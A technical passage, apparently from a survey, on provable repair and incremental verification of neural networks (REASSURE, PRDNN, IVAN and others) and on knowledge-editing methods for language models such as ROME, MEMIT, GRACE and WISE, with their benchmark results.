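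Low-precision arithmetic is a further problem for REASSURE. Its gate adds up one ramp per face of the region and subtracts the number of faces minus one. With 512 faces, the sum must fall smoothly from 512 to 511 as the input leaves the region. In 16-bit half precision, a common format for neural networks, numbers in this range are 0.25 apart, so the gate can take only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The output would change in jumps, losing the continuity that is one of the method's main advantages. Adding up how far each ramp has fallen below 1, and subtracting the total from 1, avoids most of the rounding error.

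Memory is not always the main constraint on adding parameters. The 45 ACAS Xu networks together have about 600,000 parameters. Doubling that number would bring their total size to about 5 MB at four bytes per parameter, far less than the lookup table of over 2 GB that they were meant to replace. In a controller built directly as a circuit, as in ReachECO, chip area may matter more than memory.

### Repairs that accumulate

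A network may need many repairs while it is in use. Direct edits never make it larger, but a new edit can undo an old one, as Fu and Li warn. To prevent this, each new repair has to include all the earlier repair points among its constraints. Each repair therefore takes longer to calculate, but the network's running time stays the same. The same is true of a decoupled network, as long as every repair edits the same layer. Editing another layer adds a second set of weights for that layer, until every layer has two sets.

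Patches accumulate in the running system. If a new faulty region does not touch any of the old ones, REASSURE can add another patch. If it does, the new region joins a list of overlapping regions, and every earlier correction in that list must be extended to cover it. The old patches then need new connections, although their weights stay the same. Requests to delete training data also lead to patches and could arrive as often as new faults, but patching only representative examples, as Li and colleagues do for large deletions, keeps the number of patches down.

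Some patches can be merged without changing the function. Neighbouring regions can share one if the same correction suits both and together they form a convex shape, because the gate then needs only the outer faces. A linear patch on the last layer's inputs can even disappear into the existing weights if it is always on. If the last layer computes Wh + b from the hidden values h, and the patch adds Ch + d, their sum is

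(W + C)h + (b + d),

which is an ordinary last layer of the original size. But this removes the gate, so the correction applies to every input and can have the same side effects as any other last-layer edit.

Patches with different gates generally can't be folded into the old weights exactly, because they add boundaries that the original units can't reproduce. One could instead train a new network of the original size to approximate the patched one, as the ACAS Xu networks were trained to approximate their lookup table. That would remove the accumulated patches, but the new network wouldn't match the patched one exactly and might repeat some of the errors that the patches had corrected.

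## What must be verified again after a repair

A provable repair guarantees correct outputs only for the inputs it covers. It can break any other properties that a verifier proved for the original network. For example, repairing the collision-avoidance network N2,9 to satisfy property φ8 could make it violate another safety rule that it used to obey. How much of the earlier verification still holds depends on the type of repair.

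| Type of repair | What the repair itself proves | Earlier proofs about other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight edit | The listed points or polytopes are correct | All need checking again |
| Decoupled network | The listed points or polytopes are correct | All need checking again, but the linear regions are the same |
| Patch with a support network | The repaired linear regions are correct | Valid outside the regions and the strips around them |
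| Patch with an exact external gate | The gated regions are correct | Valid everywhere outside the gates |

### Reusing an old proof after a direct edit

A changed weight can affect the output for any input, so every property verified before the repair must be verified again. Parts of the earlier calculation may still be usable. For example, if the repair edits only the output layer, the hidden values don't change, and the verifier's earlier bounds on them still hold.

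In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) calculate how large an edit to the last layer can be before the old proof fails. Suppose the proof shows that an output is always at least 3 above its limit, and that the vector of hidden values feeding into it never has a length above 10. Changing the output's incoming weights by a vector of length δ then moves the output by at most 10δ. The old proof therefore still holds for any edit with δ up to 0.3, but if the output had been only just above its limit, the proof would cover only much smaller edits.

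For other edits, their tool IVAN reuses the structure of the proof. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound on the output over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier picks a hidden unit and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, which gives tighter bounds. These splits form a tree, and the proof is complete once the bound is tight enough at every leaf.

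The old tree remains useful because every input switches each unit either on or off, whatever the weights are. Its leaves therefore still cover all possible cases. IVAN recalculates the bounds at the leaves with the new weights and splits further only where a bound is no longer good enough. It also prunes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time. Ugare and colleagues illustrate this with a network of four ReLU units whose weights change slightly:

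| Method | Bounds calculated | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start from the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| Start from scratch, trying the most useful splits first | 5 | 2 |
| Start from the pruned tree | 3 | 0 |

In the main experiments with IVAN, the updated networks were copies of the originals with weights rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. IVAN verified image classifiers 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as verifying them from scratch after 16-bit rounding, and 1.25 to 2 times as fast after 8-bit rounding. For ACAS Xu, it was 9.5 times as fast after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit rounding. The largest speedup on a single property was 43-fold, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

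With random changes of 2% to every weight, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a new proof. But with changes of 10%, it was slower than a new proof on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

Ugare and colleagues name repair as one reason to build a tool like IVAN, but their experiments don't include repaired networks. A repair typically changes one layer, sometimes by a lot. In APRNN's small example, one weight goes from −1 to −0.4. The old search for the violated property also stopped at the first counterexample, so its tree may be far from a complete proof. IVAN should help more with the properties that held before the repair, since their trees are complete.

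Some verifiers instead pass the whole problem to a general solver as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit with sum s and output y needs one variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ Ma, y ≤ s + M(1 − a).

M is a constant upper bound on |s|. The inequalities force y = s when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0.

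Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, study how much of an earlier run such a solver can reuse. If only the constants in the constraints change, the solver can convert the old bounds into valid new ones. If the coefficients change, it can keep the search tree, but the old bounds may be wrong. Because weights are coefficients and biases are constants, a repair that edits only biases should let the solver reuse more of the earlier run, as long as M is still large enough. If a repair adds layers, the solver may not be able to reuse anything.

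Reuse saved time in most of their tests, which also varied the inputs and the size of the input region. With reuse, they solved some problems that had timed out when started from scratch. They used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that they do not consider state of the art for this task. Ugare and colleagues had tried the same idea with the commercial solver Gurobi and found hardly any speed-up.

Faster but incomplete verifiers can store proof templates. A template is a box of hidden values at some layer from which the remaining layers always produce a correct output. If the hidden values for a new input set fit into the box, the verifier can stop there. A template stays valid after an edit to an earlier layer, because the layers after it have not changed. But Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, find that the benefit varies widely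 between networks and that templates can even slow verification. Their tool predicts whether templates will help and where to place them, and verification with it was on average 1.13 times as fast as with an earlier template method.

### Proofs that survive a patch

With exact external gates, an old proof about an input set still holds if the set doesn't overlap any gate's region. If the set and a gate's region are both boxes, comparing their bounds shows whether they overlap. Any overlap is also a box, and only that box needs a new proof, which must cover the network and patch together.

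If the original network failed a property and patches now cover all the faulty regions found so far, the verifier still has to check the original network on the rest of the input set. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide a way to speed this up in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Their method records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neuron states that the verifier has ruled out as a source of violations. They prove that a conflict stays valid when the input set shrinks and the network stays the same, as happens here, but the proof does not cover edited weights. Reusing conflicts made verification up to 1.9 times as fast in their tests, which did not involve repair.

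PatchPro has an exact gate for its stored balls, but *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* also defines a rule that activates patches outside those balls. Proofs from before the repair still hold unchanged only where this rule selects no patch. Such cases are rare if the rule selects all patches for the predicted class.

An old robustness proof may still be easy to update. If the original network predicts "cat" throughout a new ball that touches no stored ball, the same cat patches are active everywhere in the new ball. When the patches are linear in the pixels, one can calculate the minimum amount their sum adds to the lead of "cat" over each other class. If none of these minimums is negative, the old proof still holds.

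REASSURE's patch is zero only beyond the strip around the repaired region. Let z again measure how far an input is on the inner side of a face. If z is at most −1/γ for one face throughout an input set, the patch is zero there and the old proof still holds. For a box, the signs of the face's coefficients identify the corner where z is largest, so this test takes one short calculation per face. If no face passes, splitting the box may help. A patch that starts from a hidden layer first requires bounds on the hidden values, and these bounds can overlap the strip even when the inputs look very different from the repaired ones.

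The thin strips need a new proof because Fu and Li's guarantee for neighbouring regions doesn't specify a value for γ and can fail for some rules. Their 87 HCAS regions have an average of 3.28 faces each, so there are about 285 strips to check. Where patches overlap, each check must include every overlapping patch.

### Checking a decoupled network at its corners

Because a value edit does not change the linear regions, a verifier that proved a property by listing the regions and testing their corners can reuse the list and recalculate only the outputs there. The new output at a corner x is N(x) + J_x Δ, which takes one matrix multiplication if J_x is available.

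This works for lines and planes, where PRDNN can list the regions. The full five-dimensional input of an ACAS Xu network has too many regions to list, so a branch-and-bound search is more realistic. Conflicts from an earlier search would remain valid if they are combinations of states that no input in the set can produce, because these depend only on the activation channel, which the repair did not change. The verifier needs to recheck any combination it ruled out because the outputs were correct.

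Sotoudeh and Thakur's check from each side is not always enough for inputs exactly on a boundary, where the repaired function can jump. For example, suppose the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) must output at least 1 for every x from −1 to 1. The smallest repair of the hidden value layer raises both biases from 0 to 1. The output is then x + 1 to the right of 0 and −x + 1 to the left, so every corner passes when checked from its own side. But at x = 0 both activation sums are 0, so software that treats a sum of 0 as "off" switches off both units and outputs 0, which violates the requirement.

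To prevent this, the software can assign each boundary point to one of the neighbouring regions and use that region's on and off states. A unit's sum can easily be exactly 0. For example, when an image is all black, with pixel values of 0, every first-layer unit without a bias has a sum of 0.

External gates also have boundaries, but these cause less trouble. PatchPro's balls include their edges, so the patch is active on the edge. A verifier that checks the original network just outside a ball will usually include the edge too, since most tools use "at most" and "at least" rather than strict inequalities. Because the original network is continuous, a clear violation on the edge means there are violations just outside it too. The verifier can raise a false alarm only if the output is exactly at its limit.

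### What a complete verifier has to solve

A decoupled network has twice as many units as the original, but a mixed-integer program does not need twice as many on/off variables. A value unit is on exactly when its activation unit is on, so it can use the same variable a. If t is the value unit's sum and v its output, the constraints are

−Ma ≤ v ≤ Ma and t − M(1 − a) ≤ v ≤ t + M(1 − a).

They give v = t when a = 1, even if t is negative, and v = 0 when a = 0. N2,9 would need at most 300 such variables before and after the repair.

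This encoding also catches the error at x = 0 in the example. When an activation sum is exactly 0, the constraints allow a to be either 0 or 1, so the solver checks the case where both units are off and finds the output of 0. It may also check combinations that the software never uses, so it can report a violation that does not occur in practice.

A REASSURE patch needs new on/off variables. Each face takes two ReLU units, the support network one more, and each output of the correction another two. For an HCAS region with 3.28 faces and five outputs, that is

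2 × 3.28 + 1 + 2 × 5 ≈ 18 units.

The 87 patches therefore add more than 1,500 units to the original 125, and stitching neighbouring patches together takes further units.

A simpler formula for the support network needs only one unit per face:

g(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(−γz₁) − … − ReLU(−γz_m)).

Inside the region, all the inner terms are 0 and g is 1. When the input is 1/γ or more beyond any face, the term for that face is at least 1 and g is 0. In between, the formula gives the same values as Fu and Li's. The formula reduces the count to about 14 units per region.

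Most of these units do not make the search harder when the input box is small. Das and colleagues call a unit stable if the bounds on its sum show that it is on for the entire box or off for the entire box. A stable unit acts as a linear function, so the verifier does not have to split on it. If a box lies well beyond one face of a repaired region, g is 0 throughout the box, so the units that apply the correction are off too. This is usually true of a small box for nearly all of the 87 patches.

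The verifier's bounds have to be tight enough to show this. If γ is 10,000 and z runs from 0.01 to 0.02 over the box, the two ReLU units in Fu and Li's ramp range from 101 to 201 and from 100 to 200. The ramp is their difference, which is always 1, but a verifier that subtracts one range from the other gets −99 to 101. DeepPoly avoids this problem by tracking how both units depend on the input. The problem does not arise in the one-unit formula, because the unit is off.

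Large boxes are harder to verify because they touch many strips and leave many units unstable. HCAS has only three inputs, so a verifier can cut the input set into small boxes instead of splitting on units. Cutting up the input set quickly becomes impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels.

### File formats and supported gates

Verifiers usually read the network from one file, commonly in ONNX format, and the property from another, for example in VNN-LIB format. The property describes the input set and the outputs to check.

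A network with a REASSURE patch consists of weighted sums and ReLU units, so ONNX can store it and most verifiers can in principle process it. Tools that accept only a plain sequence of layers need the patch merged into the original layers, which makes those layers wider.

A decoupled network needs a comparison and a multiplication at each value unit. ONNX has both operations, but verifiers typically support only part of the format, and one built for ordinary ReLU layers will reject the file. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also supports the sign function, which can produce an on/off signal a. REASSURE's formula can then replace the multiplication:

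ReLU(t − K(1 − a)) − ReLU(−t − K(1 − a)).

This equals t if a = 1 and 0 if a = 0, provided K ≥ |t|. But it adds two ReLU units for each value unit, which loses the advantage of shared on/off variables.

An external gate can be left out of the network file. For a PatchPro ball, the ONNX file can contain the sum of the network and the patch, while the VNN-LIB file limits the inputs to the ball. The verifier then has an ordinary ReLU problem. The area outside a box is harder to describe because an input is outside if any of its coordinates is too low or too high. That makes two cases per coordinate, or ten for five inputs and 1,568 for a 784-pixel digit image. These cases need no new check where an existing proof about the original network covers them.

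### Rounding errors and steep slopes

Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the running network rounds its sums. In an ordinary ReLU network, a rounding error that gives a sum near 0 the wrong sign changes the unit's output only slightly, but in the decoupled repair of N with value weights of 1.6 and 2.133, the same error near x = 1 changes the output by 1.133. A careful check would therefore consider the unit both on and off wherever its activation sum is closer to 0 than the largest possible rounding error.

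REASSURE has a different problem, in that rounding error can switch a patch off deep inside the region it should correct. The ramp computes ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz), which should equal 1 there. With γ = 10,000 and z = 5,000, γz is 50 million. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring representable numbers of this size are 4 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, the ramp returns 0, and the input gets no correction. Scaling the inputs down makes this less likely. The one-unit formula prevents it, since ReLU(−γz) is exactly 0 inside the region.

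Solvers have their own tolerances. By default, Gurobi allows a constraint to be violated by up to 0.000001 and an on/off variable to differ from 0 or 1 by up to 0.00001. With γ = 10,000, an error of 0.000001 in z changes the ramp by 0.01. Steep patches also require a large M. If M is 100,000, a variable that is 0.00001 instead of 0 allows a unit that should be off to output 1.

Choosing M too small is worse, because the program then leaves out real inputs. When Bosman and colleagues convert constraints for SYMPHONY, they set M to 100 if the file gives no upper limit for a variable. A patch unit with γ = 10,000 exceeds 100 when z is above 0.01, so with this M the solver would exclude most of the repaired region and could report a proof that does not cover it.

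Box-shaped external gates are much less sensitive to rounding errors because they compare each input value with a stored limit, which involves no rounding. Gates with slanted faces first calculate a weighted sum, and rounding in that sum can make them misclassify inputs very close to a face.

### When the loop of verification and repair ends

A repair loop corrects all known counterexamples in each round and ends when the verifier proves the property or the repair method finds that no repair exists. Goldberger and colleagues stopped their loop after several days. Tools like IVAN might have helped because the edits were tiny.

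The loop can also go on forever. Suppose the network is ReLU(x) + b, where b starts at 0 and is the only parameter that may change. The output must be at most 0 for x from 0 to 1. If the verifier returns x = 0.5, the smallest repair is b = −0.5. The verifier might then return x = 0.75, which leads to b = −0.75, then x = 0.875, and so on. Every repair is correct for the known counterexamples, but b never reaches the required −1. If the verifier always returned the worst counterexample, it would start with x = 1, and the loop would end after one repair.

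In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) prove that the repair loop ends for some simpler models, such as linear regression, and show that it can fail to end in a more general setting. They do not find a guarantee that it ends for neural networks.

In the example, a safety margin is enough to make the loop end. If each repair has to lower the output at the known counterexamples to −0.1, every new counterexample must be more than 0.1 above the last, so at most ten repairs are possible. The drawback is that b may end up as low as −1.1.

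The same argument works for any ReLU network whose inputs and weights stay within fixed limits, if the repair step always finds a solution or proves that there is none. Limiting the weights limits the network's slope. If the slope is at most S, correcting one input with margin m also corrects every input within a distance of m/S. Each new counterexample must therefore lie more than m/S from all earlier ones, and a bounded input set can contain only finitely many such points. With many input dimensions, this number can be far too large to be useful.

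The margin should also be larger than the combined tolerances of the solver and the verifier. Otherwise, the verifier may report the same counterexample again.

Decoupled networks can be discontinuous, so the slope argument does not apply to them. But repair does not move their linear regions. Each time the verifier finds a counterexample, the repair loop can therefore take the linear region containing it, restrict that region to the specified input set, and add all the resulting corners to PRDNN's linear program. The restricted region then stays correct in all later rounds, except possibly on its boundary. The loop must end because the number of regions is finite, and it only has to list the corners of regions where the verifier found a fault.

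With REASSURE, each round can patch the linear region that contains the counterexample. The process also ends after finitely many rounds if the strips cause no new errors. But every patch adds units to the network, so each verification may take longer than the last.

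## Weight edits and added modules in language models

A developer can likewise correct a language model's wrong answer by changing the weights or by leaving them alone and adding a module. Small networks allow proofs that a repair works, but people can ask a language model for one fact in countless ways, and no method proves that a corrected model gives the new answer to all of them. Researchers therefore test samples. They check whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit, whether it also gives that answer to paraphrases (generalisation), and whether its answers to other questions stay the same (locality).

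A language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Most edits target a feed-forward layer, which processes each token in two steps. It first turns the token's hidden values into a list of numbers k, called a key, and then multiplies the key by a weight matrix W. Later layers use the result.

### Writing facts into the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, their method ROME first records the key k at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts in front of the name. Gradient descent then finds a value v that would lead the model to predict "Paris" if the layer returned it. Finally, ROME replaces W with

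W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, records which directions the keys of ordinary text use most. The added matrix is one column times one row, so the edit is called "rank-one". The edited layer returns exactly v for k, and dividing by C steers the change away from heavily used directions.

Suppose each key has two numbers, the output has one, and W = (1, 0). Keys from ordinary text lie mostly along the first direction, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key k = (1, 1) gives 1 and should give 3. Then C⁻¹k = (1/9, 1), Λ = 1.8, and the new weights are (1.2, 1.8). The output for the common key (1, 0) rises only from 1 to 1.2, but the output for the rarer key (0, 1) rises from 0 to 1.8.

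Any other key k′ receives the intended change multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. This factor is ROME's closest equivalent to a gate. It is 0.1 for the key (1, 0) and 0.9 for (0, 1). Unlike REASSURE's support network, it does not stay at zero across a whole region, so most unrelated keys receive a little of the edit. It also has no upper limit, so the key (0, 2) receives 1.8 times the intended change.

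A single edit of this kind does little harm. In the original tests on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 96% of paraphrases. For questions about similar subjects, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit.

MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores many facts at once. It places their keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the missing parts of their values in a matrix R, and adds

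Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to W. C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old associations count. MEMIT doesn't force the new values exactly, but balances them against the old ones. With C₀ = C, the output in the example rises to about 2.05 instead of 3. MEMIT therefore spreads the edit over several layers and recalculates what is still missing before each one. In GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, it stored 10,000 facts in one batch. The model then answered 97% of the edited prompts and 90% of the paraphrases correctly.

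However, corrections usually arrive one after another, and repeated edits did far more damage than a single batch. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B. MEMIT got 69% right when it made them together but only 4% when it made them one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that new edits to GPT-J erased earlier ones and steadily damaged neighbouring facts. Provable repair deals with this by keeping every earlier repair point as a constraint.

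AlphaEdit does something similar, but approximately. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then build a projection P that removes from any weight change Δ the part that would affect those keys. Since ΔPK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the layer returns the same values as before for all 100,000 facts. Within this limit, AlphaEdit minimises the error on the new facts plus two penalties, one on the size of the change and one on its effect on earlier edits.

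If all protected keys in the example pointed in the first direction, AlphaEdit could change only the second weight. Raising it from 0 to 2 would meet the target and leave every protected output unchanged, but the size penalty would limit the increase to 1. The key (0, 1) would not be protected.

The equation is also not exact in practice, because real keys use nearly every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues treat directions with very little use (an eigenvalue of at most 0.01) as unused. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled facts, and it is not guaranteed for others.

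After AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases. Its score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, a large loss because the test compares only two answers and random guessing would score 50%. MEMIT scored 51.6% on the same test. AlphaEdit showed no loss on separate questions about randomly chosen, unrelated facts, but damage is much more likely among similar subjects.

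### Modules and their gates

Transformer-Patcher, which Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, introduced, adds one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each wrong token. If q is the layer's input, the new output is

FFN(q) + a·v, with a = Act(q·k + b).

Training finds the neuron's key k, bias b and value v, while the original weights stay fixed. The activation a acts as the gate. With ReLU, the neuron is active for every input on one side of a flat surface, whereas REASSURE encloses its region with a ramp for each face. Only training keeps unrelated inputs on the other side, so Huang and colleagues penalise the neuron for responding to 40,000 stored inputs from other examples. With the smoother GELU function, they aim for a sum below −3, because the neuron's output at −3 is about −0.004 rather than exactly 0.

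Removing the penalty shows what a gate that opens too widely does. In a question-answering model with 139 million parameters, after roughly 140 corrections:

| Training of the neurons | Paraphrases correct | Earlier edits kept | Original test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Without the penalty | 94% | 21% | 15.4% |

In a longer run of 2,308 edits, the model kept 95% of its original test accuracy and grew by 4.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest using the added neurons as quick fixes, then occasionally fine-tuning the model on the accumulated mistakes and removing the neurons.

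In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) store each edit as a key, a radius and a trained replacement for a chosen layer's output. The key is the set of hidden values entering that layer. If a new input lies within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE substitutes the stored output. Otherwise the original model runs unchanged. This is PatchPro's ball test moved to a hidden layer, except that the user has to guess the radius instead of taking it from the specification.

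A larger radius catches more paraphrases but also changes more unrelated answers. Radii also shrink as edits accumulate, because when a new edit with a different answer comes too close to an old key, GRACE gives both keys a radius of half the distance between them. Suppose a key starts with a radius of 3, which covers a paraphrase at distance 1.5. A conflicting edit at distance 4 cuts the radius to 2, and another at distance 1 cuts it to 0.5, so the paraphrase no longer matches.

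On LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that GRACE kept 93% of 1,000 edits and left every unrelated answer unchanged, but got only 8% of paraphrases right. Varying the initial radius from 1 to 500 did not help. They blame the low paraphrase score on the shrinking radii, and argue that the hidden values at the last token poorly represent a sentence's meaning.

Missed matches alone may not explain the score of 8%. A paraphrase outside every radius gets the unedited model's answer, and the unedited model scored 36% on these questions, so misses alone should leave the score near 36%. The lower score suggests that many paraphrases landed inside the radius of another edit, unless Wang and colleagues calculated the two figures differently.

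Their own method, WISE, copies the weight matrix W of one feed-forward layer and trains only the copy W′, the "side memory". For a key k, a router computes

‖k(W′ − W)‖,

the length of the difference between the two memories' outputs (k is a row here). If this exceeds a threshold, the model uses W′, and otherwise W. Training pushes the score above 20 for edited prompts and below 5 for unrelated text.

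The threshold is the lowest score of any edit so far, so it can only fall. One poorly learned edit can lower it for all inputs, letting more of them pass the gate. The formula also means that switching memories right at the threshold makes the layer's output jump by exactly the threshold's value.

After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE answered 77% of edited prompts and 72% of paraphrases correctly, with no measured change to unrelated answers. Without the training that separates the scores, locality fell to 72%. A variant with several side memories must also choose among them, and after 3,000 edits it chose correctly only about 60% of the time.

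### Tests under realistic generation

All these success rates come from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain that the usual test supplies the correct beginning of the answer before the model predicts each further token, so an early mistake cannot lead to later ones. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, gives credit for partly correct answers, and uses the same bare prompt as the edit. In practice, nobody knows the right answer or its length in advance. PatchPro's robustness test similarly relied on information that would be unavailable in practice.

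Yang and colleagues added ordinary task instructions to the prompts, let the models write until they stopped on their own, and had another language model judge the answers. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had previously got wrong, starting from the original model each time. Six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual test. Weight edits did better than added modules in this test. ROME, which edits weights, succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 21.6% for WISE and 1.2% for GRACE, which add modules.

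Many edited models began with the right answer and then added something wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one gave the intended "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Adding the task instructions also cut GRACE's success on Llama-3-8b from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with the other lenient rules in place, presumably because the instructions moved the hidden values outside the stored radius.

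The next table shows what was left after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b, made one at a time. FT-M is a fine-tuning method. The runtime overhead figures come from the original GRACE and WISE papers, which used other models.

| Method | Edits correct, usual test | Edits correct, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept, realistic test | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 92.5% | 22.9% | 0.4% | none |
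| ROME | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0% | none |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| GRACE | 36.8% | 2.2% | 100% | 32% |
| WISE | 52.6% | 7.2% | 10.4% | about 3% |

An unedited model would have scored 0% on the edits and 100% on the unrelated answers, so GRACE hardly changed anything. This resembles REASSURE's results on foggy digits, but the weight edits did far worse here than APRNN and PRDNN did there. ROME and MEMIT broke the model and also lost the edits.

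WISE left far fewer unrelated answers unchanged than its own paper reported, and its locality on this model was only 74% even on the usual test. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so its high scores have not been checked under the same conditions.

### Long sequences in 2026

Later work has improved on these results, but the trade-off remains. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tests LLaMA3 after 300 and 6,000 edits, made one at a time, and finds that most existing methods perform poorly, particularly at 6,000. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) again finds that GRACE has perfect locality but generalises poorly after 1,000 edits. LTE, which retrieves stored edits, recognises more paraphrases but has lower locality. *LOKI* (2026) builds on protected directions. In a test with up to 600 corrections of invented biographical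 details, it learned the new text best, but some other methods preserved more of the model's other behaviour.

Weight edits take the longest to make but add no delay afterwards, while methods that store facts outside the weights are quick to update but slower to run, according to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026). *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports 0.32 seconds per prompt for its weight edit on LLaMA3, up to 2.5 times as fast as SERAC, which sends matching questions to a separate model.

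Sources disagree on whether the delay grows with the number of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes roughly linear growth for added modules, whereas Hartvigsen and colleagues measured a constant slowdown with up to about 4,500 stored keys. These findings can both be right, because the growth would become noticeable only with hundreds of thousands of keys. In a model with 4,096 hidden values per token, such as LLaMA-2-7B, comparing an input with 4,500 keys takes about 18 million multiplications, while running the model takes billions for every token.

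The finding that added modules can be large relative to the network therefore does not carry over from small networks to language models. A REASSURE patch can be larger than the digit classifier it repairs, whereas a GRACE entry in LLaMA-2-7B consists of two lists of 4,096 numbers and a radius, so 1,000 entries add about 0.1% to the model's size.

### The gap in scale

In the work described so far, the largest network whose outputs were provably repaired is the vision transformer ViT-L/32, which has roughly 300 million parameters. PRoViT edited only its last layer. MEMIT was tested on models as large as GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as ViT-L/32, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Tao and Thakur's gradient edits were applied to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, but they limit how sharply outputs respond to small input changes, which does not make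 an answer correct.

A last-layer edit like PRoViT's could in principle force the right next token for a list of prompts, with one repair point for each token of the answer, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle.

Language-model repair lacks a specification that covers paraphrases. A rule for a collision-avoidance network can specify every intruder position to which it applies, and a gate can match that region exactly. Nobody knows how to describe all the ways of asking a question as a region with flat faces. Tao and Thakur's edit of a BERT transformer covers tiny changes in the numbers that represent a sentence, but replacing a single word usually changes those numbers much more. Enlarging the region to include paraphrases could also bring in sentences with a different meaning, and the repair would then guarantee the wrong answer for those sentences.
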